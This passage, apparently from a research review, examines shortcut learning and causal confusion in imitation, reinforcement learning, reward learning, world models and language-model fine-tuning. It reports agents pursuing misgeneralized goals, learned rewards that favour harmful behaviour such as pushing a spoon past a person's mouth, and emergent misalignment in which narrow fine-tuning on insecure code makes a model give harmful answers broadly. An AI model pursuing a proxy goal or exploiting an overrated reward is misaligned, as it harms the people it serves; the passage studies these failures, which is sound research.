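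Data can overcome odds of that size if they contain enough frames where the expert changes action. In MountainCar, a search for the right graph that started from the distribution learned with this prior did better in its early stages than a search without it, and in Hopper it did about as well. The prior's preference for the copied variable was evidently not decisive in these environments.

### Whether the problem is really causal

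Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. They argue that the supposed confounder in the experiments they examined, the previous state and action, does not confound anything because all the variables are observed. If the recordings cover every situation and the network can represent the expert's rule, behavioral cloning will find that rule given unlimited data. They therefore attribute the failure to limited data or to a class of policies that cannot represent the rule. Small errors then do great harm because they are concentrated on features that the policy's own actions change. They also found that plain behavioral cloning did very well on several common benchmarks, which they consider too easy to reveal the problem.

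Spencer and colleagues agree with de Haan and colleagues that a cause hidden from the learner would lead to failure even with unlimited data, and they describe much the same feedback loop. The two groups disagree mostly about nearly equivalent rules, where more data eventually favor the right one. Some of de Haan and colleagues' policies did catch up when they had more demonstrations, which supports Spencer and colleagues on this point.

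However, the condition that the recordings cover every situation is hard to meet. A competent driver brakes on time, so even a large set of recordings of ordinary driving will contain few frames in which a pedestrian is two meters away and the car is still moving at full speed. A policy that brakes late will encounter that situation.

### Measuring how much a policy copies

Wen and colleagues measured directly how much a policy repeats itself, since a low reward can have other causes. They used six simulated robots and hid the velocities, so a policy needed at least two frames to infer how the robot was moving. They cloned an expert from pairs of frames and ran the clone. Then they trained a small separate network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone, once on the expert's runs and once on the clone's.

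The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. The mean squared error of the predictions was 3.3 times smaller for the clone with the HalfCheetah robot, and 38 times smaller with the Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move, and a walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Across the six tasks, the more predictable the clone's actions were relative to the expert's, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn.

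A clone that only smooths out random variation in the expert's movements would also be easier to predict, so predictable actions don't prove copying. Wen and colleagues tested a remedy that removes excess information about the previous action, and it raised the reward in every task, which is more direct evidence of copying.

The frames that reveal the last action also contain the velocities that a good policy needs. In five of the six tasks, clones that saw two frames did better on average than clones that saw one, although in Hopper the difference was well within the spread of the results. In HalfCheetah, the average reward was −38 with one frame and 820 with two, compared with 1,336 for the expert.

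A swap test shows more directly which input a policy uses. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to imitate an expert drone pilot, using about 5.5 million frames of simulated flight through forests. The policy's inputs included a camera image, a goal, the drone's measured velocity and the last velocity command. On held-out frames, its median error was 0.02 meters per second, but it failed all 60 test missions, crashing in about half and running out of time in the rest.

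Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. The expert's commands in two such frames typically differed by 1.13 meters per second. Swapping the previous command changed the policy's output by 0.85 meters per second and brought it close to the right answer for the other frame. Swapping the image or the goal changed the output by only 0.01 meters per second, so the policy barely used its camera even though it was flying through a forest.

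When Lee trained a new policy without access to the last command, it copied the measured velocity, which also reflects that command, and again failed every mission. Lee trained each version only once, but the effect of the swaps is too large for that to matter much.

### Larger models and more data

The drone policy had about 18 million trainable parameters, and larger models trained on more data might copy less. Yue and colleagues looked for this effect, starting with a toy version of the brake-light problem. The policy sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three random numbers. The demonstrations are perfect, and obstacles last for several steps. They scored each network by

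$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light on})$$

The score is zero if the network is equally likely to brake in both situations, and it grows without limit as the network approaches the causal rule.

A linear network can represent the causal rule by giving all its weight to the obstacle, but one with random starting weights made no progress toward that rule under gradient descent. Networks with nonlinear layers came close to it, and deeper ones did so faster. The linear network probably learns too slowly. It amounts to logistic regression, whose loss has no local minima that could trap gradient descent, and the two signals disagree at some steps in the demonstrations. With suitable step sizes and enough time, gradient descent should therefore reach the causal rule, but an experimenter who trains the network for a fixed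 time would still end up with the wrong one.

Yue and colleagues then trained models to play many 3D video games from more than 8,300 hours of human play, recorded at 20 frames a second. They deliberately gave the models past actions as input, because this made the models hold keys down for several frames, as people do. Models with little training data and no separate decoder for predicting actions copied past actions heavily.

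For the main comparison, they trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of about 500 million frames. To measure how much a model relies on the frames, they replaced random frames with ones from another scene in the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and used the KL divergence to calculate how much the model's predictions changed. This score rose with model size and the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset.

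Yue and colleagues call the result a causality score, but it measures sensitivity to images. A high score rules out a model that only repeats its action inputs, but it doesn't show that the model responds to the right part of the image. A driving model that brakes whenever the brake light is on would also get a high score, because the light is part of the image and swapping the frames would change the model's predictions. A larger model may also score higher just because its predictions are more confident and so move further when they change.

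The score also kept rising after the models had begun to overfit, and Yue and colleagues conclude that reliance on images does not always accompany good generalization. The effect of depth is also unclear because the 600-million-parameter model had nine layers and the 300-million-parameter model had twenty.

There is some evidence that larger models play better. In a simple shooting game, the largest model scored 37 and the others between 21 and 28. In a racing game, lap times showed no clear trend: the four models took 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds per lap, in order of size. Raters who did not know which model they were watching preferred the largest one, but the raters were the paper's own authors. Larger models may play better for many reasons, so these results don't isolate the effect of copying.

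### When history hurts without copying

Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which produce actions by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the copying measurement on three simulated tasks. The actions of older policies, which were trained to output a single best action, again depended more on previous actions than the expert's did. The actions of diffusion policies depended far less on previous actions than the expert's did, yet these policies still did worse when they received a longer history.

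*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports another way that using history can harm a policy. In one task, a robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions change between runs, so it has to keep track of how many digits it has entered. That number is a real cause of the expert's next action. The researchers also trained the network to predict this number from the history. The network's predictions became more accurate on new expert runs but less accurate on the robot's own runs, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

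The network must have been inferring the count from cues that correlate with it only when an expert is in control. Elapsed time, for example, would indicate the count as long as every button press succeeds on the first attempt. A policy can therefore rely on the right variable and still fail if it estimates that variable with a shortcut. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to poor coverage, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and expert demonstrations contain very few of them.

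Longer histories do not always make imitators less successful. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies with different history lengths, architectures and amounts of data. With a suitable architecture, policies that saw up to 80 past steps often did well, and where a longer history did reduce success, more data usually narrowed the gap. One common architecture failed in many of the same tests, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism about long histories. When long-history policies failed, it was usually because of clumsy object handling rather than loss of memory. Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has yet rigorously tested how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

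### More data from the same source can make a policy worse

*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) uses a simulated robot arm to test whether unlimited demonstrations fix the problem, as they should if limited data were the whole explanation. The expert is a program written so that its movements, like those in human demonstrations, are smooth, strongly correlated over time, varied in strategy, and confined to a narrow range of situations. It can produce up to 200,000 steps a second, so a policy can train on a constant stream of new examples.

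Trained on this stream, policies that saw the last 24 states as well as the current one had lower training losses than policies that saw only the current state, but they could perform worse at the task. Overfitting can't explain this, because the training data were always new. Park and Levine offer two explanations without choosing between them: the policies may have copied the previous action, or the larger input may have given them more ways to encounter something unfamiliar. The result does not contradict Spencer and colleagues' theory, because the theory also requires the data to cover every situation, and an endless stream of narrow demonstrations does not.

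Park and Levine also found that a larger dataset can make a policy slightly worse. On a task with one block, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did less well than policies trained on 10,000. On a task with a drawer and a window, the same happened with 30,000 and 10,000. The differences were small but statistically significant, and the researchers averaged over four independently drawn datasets of each size. They examined several explanations:

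- **Different data.** Researchers who had seen this effect before suspected that their larger datasets came from a different distribution. Here both sizes came from the same program with the same settings, which excludes that explanation.
- **The wrong measure of error.** The loss used in training might not reflect how good the actions are. The squared error of the actions followed performance more closely, but it did not fully account for the reversal either.
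- **Too small a network.** The effect remained in networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters, so limited capacity alone can't explain it.

Their remaining hypothesis is that a policy that overfits a small dataset stays close to individual demonstrations and so avoids drifting into unfamiliar situations. They have not tested this directly. Under the description-length account, more data can do harm, as in the colored-digit experiment, where networks with enough data switched from relying on digit shape to relying on memorized watermarks. Nobody has checked whether the robot policies changed rules similarly.

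In another test, Park and Levine gave policies the same information on different scales. Multiplying the position coordinates by 0.1 or 10 barely changed the training and validation errors, even with unlimited data, but it changed the success rate substantially. The effect resembles that of signal strength in the earlier weighted-sum model. The difference between the policies appeared when Park and Levine compared each policy's actions with the expert program's in situations that the policy itself had reached.

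## Goals, rewards and world models that fit the same data

An imitator like the one that brakes for the dashboard light only has to learn which action follows which observation. Other learners have to infer a goal to pursue, a reward that explains someone's choices, or a law that governs what happens next. Here too, more than one answer can fit the training data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. An agent trained in such an environment may pursue the wrong objective outside those distributions.

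To show that a simplicity prior made a learner settle on the wrong candidate, an experimenter has to change the learner's preference, keep the data fixed and see whether the choice changes. Teney and colleagues came close to this with joined images of digits and objects like those described earlier, where changing the activation function changed which half of the image the networks relied on. Few studies of goals, rewards or laws include a comparable test.

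### Agents that run past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. The agents played CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

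Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills under new conditions but appears to use them for a different goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example.

The agents did not ignore the coin completely, since they missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomizing it in more levels reduced the failure further.

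A single training run could also produce two different shortcuts. The agent's actor, which chooses actions, learned to move right, while its critic, which estimates future reward, learned to value being at the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

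Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitute goals that give more frequent feedback than the real goal, or that rely on features that are simpler or that the learner otherwise favors. They did not measure the simplicity of any goal or vary how strongly the agents preferred simplicity. One of their experiments fits the feedback explanation better than the simplicity one. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys were scarce in the training mazes and finding one took most of the effort, whereas "collect keys" is not obviously a shorter description than "open chests."

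### Rare counterexamples and salient features

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training in which a few levels do separate the two goals. Suppose the return from each level lies between 0 and 1, and the goals conflict in a share α of the levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If α is 1%, its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that guarantees only an average return within ε of the best may produce such an agent whenever α ≤ ε.

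This theorem shows that the failure is possible but not that it is likely, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that they do not model the learner's bias. In their experiments, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. Standard training produced agents that headed for the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of levels was enough to prevent the equivalent failure. The difference may be because a corner is easier to learn than a dish, but the experiments did not test this.

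Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which features agents come to pursue. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and color, and most of the agents then trained on a second object. Afterward, each agent chose between pairs of objects, including pairs with new shapes and colors. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent even though nothing in training required them to be.

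Shape usually influenced these preferences more than color did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two studies used different images and networks, so their results do not contradict each other. But predicting both results from a general preference for simplicity would have required specifying what is simple for each network.

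Brown and Young fitted a model in which each feature has a salience *s*. In its simplest version, where training on one feature does not affect the value of another, an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on one object divides the value of that object as follows:

$$\text{share of value on shape} = \frac{s_{\text{shape}}^2}{s_{\text{shape}}^2 + s_{\text{color}}^2}$$

Signal strength had the same squared effect in the earlier weighted-sum model of the light and the obstacle. Suppose a cross shape has a salience of 2 and every color has a salience of 1. After the agent trains on a red cross, the shape carries 80% of the value and red carries 20%. When the agent then trains on a black cross, the shape already supplies 80% of the value. Shape and color split the remaining 20% in the same four-to-one ratio, so black gets only 4%. Black would have received 20% if the agent had trained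 on the black cross alone.

The agents showed this pattern. Features from the first stage kept their value after the second, and a feature shared by both stages hindered learning new ones. But a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once. They estimated salience from the agents' choices, so it reflects which features the agents relied on but doesn't show that those features had shorter descriptions.

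Some theoretical work assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider language models rewarded only for correct final answers. They assume that a shortcut predicts the training reward so well that the real reasoning adds nothing to the prediction, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. They then derive that training favors a model based on the shortcut. Their result therefore depends on shortcuts being easier to learn and is not evidence that they are.

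### Reward models that approve of bad behavior

The coin agents trained with the correct reward. Often nobody can write the reward down, so developers learn it from people's comparisons between pairs of behaviors. The usual method assumes that a person prefers behavior *B* to behavior *A* with probability

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where *r* is the total reward of each behavior. A network learns the *r* that makes the recorded choices most likely, and an agent then trains to maximize it.

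Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. The researchers had written the true rewards, so they could generate comparisons automatically and check the results. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons and had all the information it needed.

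| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so poor optimization does not explain the failures. In Reacher, the learned reward was 45.0 for an arm that spun very fast and 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward.

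The Feeding task shows how two rewards can fit the same data. Let *d* be the distance of the spoon in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The right reward is close to −|*d*|, which is highest at the mouth. In most of the recorded behavior, the spoon approached from the front, where *d* is positive and the wrong reward, −*d*, equals −|*d*|, so comparing two such approaches cannot distinguish the rewards. But at 10 centimeters behind the mouth, −|*d*| is −10 and −*d* is +10. An agent that maximizes −*d* will try to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, which is what the robot learned to do.

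Taking an absolute value adds a step, so −*d* has the shorter description. A simplicity prior would explain the result, but Tien and colleagues attribute it to the lopsided data and did not test whether a network with a different bias would produce a different result.

They did vary which features the reward model could see. In Reacher, the joint angles and speeds do not affect the true reward. The more of these irrelevant features they left in the input, the worse the policy was, and removing all of them improved it greatly. Accuracy on new comparisons also rose slightly, so the comparisons must have contained some evidence against the irrelevant features. The two rewards were nearly equivalent on these data, and a larger or more varied set of comparisons might have separated them. The experiment shows that giving the reward model correlated but irrelevant features harms the policy, but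 not that the network preferred those features because they were simpler, since removing a feature removes every rule that uses it, whether short or long.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this failure reward confusion and treats it as causal confusion in reward learning. Reward confusion can be worse than an imitator's failure, because an agent that maximizes the learned reward searches for situations that the reward overrates.

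### Why simplicity cannot separate what people want from how they plan

Tien and colleagues knew how their simulated judge turned rewards into choices. With a real person, both the reward and the way the person acts on it are unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a simplicity prior cannot separate the two, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

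They call the person's way of turning a reward into behavior a planner. It includes the person's reasoning, mistakes and biases. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward and π the person's policy, then

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who knows π has to work backward to *p* and *R*. Many pairs give the same policy. For the human driver, they include these:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
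| The driver's real planner | The driver's real reward | The driver wants to arrive safely and sometimes makes mistakes |
| Always produces π, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The driver wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | The driver wants to do exactly what the driver does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | The driver gets every decision wrong |
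| The real planner, applied to the negative of the reward it receives | The negative of the real reward | The driver wants the opposite of a safe arrival and plans backward |

All five pairs still predict the same behavior even if the observer puts the driver on new roads or switches the brake light by hand. An intervention can distinguish rules that produce different policies, but these pairs differ only in how they explain a single policy.

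The hope is that a simplicity prior would reject the strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann show in three steps why it doesn't:

1. Any pair that fits gives a program for the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces π. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c<sub>1</sub>, where c<sub>1</sub> is the short instruction to apply one to the other.
2. The pair in the second row needs little more than π itself. Writing p<sub>π</sub> for the planner that always produces π, K(p<sub>π</sub>, 0) ≤ K(π) + c<sub>2</sub>. Similar bounds hold for the third and fourth rows.
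3. Combining the two, K(p<sub>π</sub>, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> for every pair that fits. No explanation of the driver can be more than a few bits shorter than the one in which the driver wants nothing.

The last row of the table holds because reversing the signs of both the planner's input and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, and describing the two reversals takes only a few bits. A simplicity prior therefore assigns similar probabilities to the real reward and its exact opposite, and a machine that pursued the opposite reward would do as much harm as it could.

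These results depend on the language used to measure description length. A language could assign its shortest code to the driver's real planner and reward, and a simplicity prior would then favor that pair, but designing a language to do this would require already knowing the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like reversing a sign or picking the best action take little code.

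They also conjecture that the real pair is much more complex than the strange ones, because a realistic planner has to specify exactly how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are irrational, so behavioral data do not determine how much of a decision reflects a preference and how much is a mistake.

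The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. Suppose the shortest program for the driver's behavior contains a goal and a method of planning for it. The planner in the second row can contain that whole program, including the goal, and still be paired with a reward of zero. The real pair might then have an equally short description, but it could not be more than a few bits shorter. Counting running time as well as program length does not rule out the second-row pair, because its planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex excludes the simplest strange pairs, but others can divide the complexity between the two in any proportion.

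This failure of simplicity is a mathematical result about an ideal learner, given a suitable language, not a finding about trained networks. Unlike the coin and spoon examples, it does not depend on a gap in the observations that more data could fill.

### Assumptions that make a reward recoverable

Researchers usually respond by assuming something about the planner, often that people are noisily rational, so the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. This rules out a driver who always does the opposite of what they want. But it treats mistakes as random, whereas many human mistakes are systematic. If a driver leaves home too late every day, a method based on this assumption may infer that the driver likes being late.

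Armstrong and Mindermann describe several less rigid approaches. Owain Evans and colleagues modeled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Another approach starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to the observed behavior. A third treats apparent biases as sensible ways of saving mental effort in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would wrongly assume human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

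They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision, since different motives can lead to the same action. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want him to win. If she calculated the odds from her cards, she probably wants the money. If she read Bob's confidence and called because she expected to lose, she probably wants him to win. To use this evidence, an observer needs a further assumption about what the steps in Alice's head represent.

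People often agree when they interpret one another's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which ways of pursuing it are reasonable, and that observation alone cannot supply these. Such assumptions remove only one source of ambiguity. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of a judge that followed a known rule, and the models still failed.

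### Orbits without Newton's law

A world model is an internal account of how an environment works, and a system can predict accurately even if its world model is wrong. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

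A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on ten million simulated solar systems, given as sequences of coordinates. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. It was then trained further on other quantities that depend on the same physical state of masses, positions and velocities. A model that had learned to represent this state should generalize sensibly from a few examples of these quantities. Instead, the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

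The model's predictions of gravitational force were also poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that summarized these predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true state, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

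Part of this comparison may be unfair to the transformer. The force on a small planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass is hard to infer from the planet's path because it barely affects the planet's acceleration. This could make the predicted forces too large or too small, but it does not explain why they did not vary with the inverse square of the distance.

Newton's law fits on one line, so a strong bias toward short formulas should have led the network to it rather than to five unrelated formulas. The result therefore does not show that a simplicity prior led to the wrong law. Either the network had no such bias, or Newton's law was not short in the terms available to it.

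*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for the second explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own token with random starting values, so neighboring positions were initially as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly recovered the order of the positions. Its internal representation of a circular orbit was four fuzzy clouds.

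Without a map of positions, the network can't easily calculate the distances it needs to apply an inverse-square law. There are 7,000! ways to order 7,000 unlabeled intervals, so specifying the right order adds about 79,000 bits per coordinate to the law's description. Ordinary numbers already contain that order, so they require no extra bits.

Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, which kept small errors from building up. The transformer then learned a version of Kepler's account, fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continuing the curve. To get Newton's, they also had to shorten the history the network could use. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

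$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec{a}_t$$

where the acceleration **a** is the gravitational force divided by the planet's mass. The last two positions and the acceleration are enough. With a long history, the network could fit the whole ellipse. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the force.

Both accounts predict the same orbits, and the researchers obtained one or the other by changing the learner. The studies of goals and rewards lack this kind of test. The result shows that the learner's bias determines which law it finds, but the bias that mattered was toward recent information, and the researchers did not have to make the network prefer shorter rules in general.

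Experiments with the board game Othello give a clearer hint of simplification. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of networks to predict the next move from the moves so far. The networks nearly always chose legal moves, but when trained further to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong. Many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks also tended to treat different positions alike when the legal moves were the same. A simplicity prior could explain this, since merging such positions leaves fewer distinctions to represent. The training objective could also explain it, since the networks were trained only to predict the next move.

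### Narrow training that changes a model broadly

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, raises the same problem for language models. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Every training example involves code, so at least two rules fit the data equally well. The narrow rule is "write harmful code when someone asks for code," and the general rule is "give harmful answers." The narrow rule needs an extra condition. If that condition takes 15 bits to state, a simplicity prior favors the general rule by 2<sup>15</sup> to 1, or about 33,000 to 1.

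This explanation depends on what the description has to cover. The original model already gives helpful answers on other subjects, so a description that lists only what fine-tuning changes has to cover thousands of subjects for the general rule but only one for the narrow rule. The general rule is then shorter only if the model has an internal feature that controls harmful behavior across subjects, so that one adjustment changes its behavior on all of them.

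In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced a simplified version of the effect by adding rank-1 adapters to only nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two lists of numbers, so a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns needs 10,000 new numbers instead of 25 million. The size of the adapters puts an upper limit on the description length of the general rule in that model. To conclude that the general rule is shorter than the narrow one, one would also need to know how small an adjustment could produce the narrow rule.

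Norm, stability and efficiency are three ways to compare the two adjustments. The norm is the overall size of the weight change, stability is how much random disturbance the change can tolerate before the loss rises, and efficiency is how low the loss gets for a given norm. These can be related to description length. Storing a number of size *w* to within an error δ takes roughly log<sub>2</sub>(*w*/δ) bits, so halving the weights saves one bit per weight, and doubling the error that the solution tolerates saves another. Efficiency weighs the size of the change against the fit to the data, much as an MDL score does.

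Such a comparison would still measure description length relative to one pretrained network, without counting that network's own weights. A general rule that has a short description relative to one model might need a long one relative to another that learned different features. The measures can also disagree, since a solution with a small norm may need very precise values.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for a narrower solution by changing the learning-rate schedule. According to a summary of the paper, they tried 29 schedules on one model and one subject, and none gave better behavior on other subjects with an equal or lower training loss. This would be expected if the general solution is easier to reach, but they varied only the learning-rate schedule, so a narrow solution may exist that none of these schedules would find.

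They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterward. The damage varied across questions, so "give harmful answers" oversimplifies what the models learned. The predictability supports the view that the pretrained network largely determines how narrow fine-tuning generalizes.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the effect. Its experiments also produced broad misalignment from narrow data, and at first a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately. Most of that rapid recovery depended on response length, which differed between the good and bad examples. When the researchers equalized the lengths and kept the meaning the same, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

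## Training data that separate the causal rule from the shortcut

In most of the failures described so far, the training data rarely or never separated the shortcut from the cause. The light was on when the driver braked, and the coin was at the end of the level. An obvious remedy is to collect examples where one appears without the other, or to give more weight to the few that exist. How well this works depends on how the learner handles exceptions and on whether the added variety breaks the correlation between the shortcut and the right action.

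### How many counterexamples it takes

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 recorded frames, the two rules agree on all but one. In that frame, a loose wire kept the light off while the driver braked for a pedestrian, so only the obstacle rule predicts the braking correctly. The light rule can still fit the recordings by treating the frame as an exception, which adds about 15 bits. Picking one frame out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, and the rest comes from predicting the other frames with slightly less than complete certainty. Under the description lengths assumed earlier, the exception brings the light rule from 20 bits to about 35, still far fewer than the obstacle rule's 2,000.

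For *k* counterexamples scattered among *N* frames, the cost to the light rule is about

$$N\,H(k/N), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Counterexamples in 10,000 frames | Cost of the exceptions | Light rule's total | Obstacle rule's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 bits | 35 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 100 | 808 bits | 828 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 307 | 1,979 bits | 1,999 bits | 2,000 bits |
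| 400 | 2,423 bits | 2,443 bits | 2,000 bits |

The tie comes at about 307 counterexamples, or 3% of the frames. This percentage changes with the number of frames. In a million frames, about 140 counterexamples are enough, because identifying each one takes more bits. With fewer than 1,980 frames, no number of counterexamples is enough, because listing every action takes only one bit per frame. In the earlier maze experiments, the share of separating levels that prevented the failure also varied by shortcut.

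The count assumes that the counterexamples are scattered. If a bulb is dead for a whole drive, each three-second stop produces thirty misleading frames in a row, and ten stops produce 300. Storing 300 scattered frames as exceptions to the light rule would take about 1,940 bits. But a learner can store a run of frames as one exception with a starting point and a length, which takes fewer than 20 bits, so the ten stops take fewer than 200. The number of extra bits the light rule needs therefore depends more on the number of separate events than on the number of frames.

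A learner that tolerates no errors needs only one counterexample if it has to choose between the two plain rules, because that frame eliminates the light rule. If the learner can add exceptions, one counterexample is not enough, because the 35-bit rule fits every frame and is still the shortest.

Large networks can memorize exceptions to a shortcut. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) proposes that systems trained to zero error quickly learn a simple pattern that covers most of the examples, then memorize the ones that contradict it. In the paper's example, a classifier has to tell cows from camels in photographs where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The classifier learns the landscape colors and memorizes the few training photographs of cows on beaches, then misclassifies new photographs of cows on beaches. Shah and colleagues' networks appear to have done the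 same when the simple feature was right 95% of the time.

### Giving rare cases more weight

Reweighting makes each counterexample count several times in the training loss. With 100 counterexamples in 10,000 frames, the light rule has the lower total. If each counterexample counts four times, the light rule's errors take about 2,440 bits to encode instead of 808, and the obstacle rule has the lower total.

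Discarding ordinary frames does not have this effect. If engineers keep the 100 counterexamples and only 900 other frames, the counterexamples make up 10% of the data, but encoding the light rule's errors takes only 469 bits. With fewer frames to predict, a long rule has less opportunity to save enough bits to offset its length.

Developers also have to find the cases that deserve more weight. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Group DRO minimizes the loss on whichever group of examples has the highest loss, so someone has to label the groups. JTT ("just train twice") trains an ordinary model and then gives more weight to the examples that model got wrong. Learning from Failure uses a deliberately biased model for the same purpose, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task. In the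 car example, JTT would find the frames where the light is misleading, provided the first round of training stops before the network memorizes them.

Memorization also limits what reweighting can achieve. A list of 100 exceptions takes about 800 bits whatever their weight in the loss, and a light rule with that list makes no errors on the training frames. A learner that can store the list can therefore keep the shortcut at any weight. Reweighting also can't help if no recorded frame separates the two rules.

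### Recordings from many environments

A shortcut can become longer than the causal rule even if no frame contradicts it. Suppose the recordings come from many car models, and in every model the light comes on in the same frame as the driver brakes, but its position and shape differ from one dashboard to the next. The learner needs another 20 bits to specify the light for each model, but it has to specify what an obstacle looks like only once, which takes 2,000 bits. With *m* models, the shortcut takes 20*m* bits, so the two rules are equally long at 100 models. Beyond that, a simplicity prior favors the causal rule.

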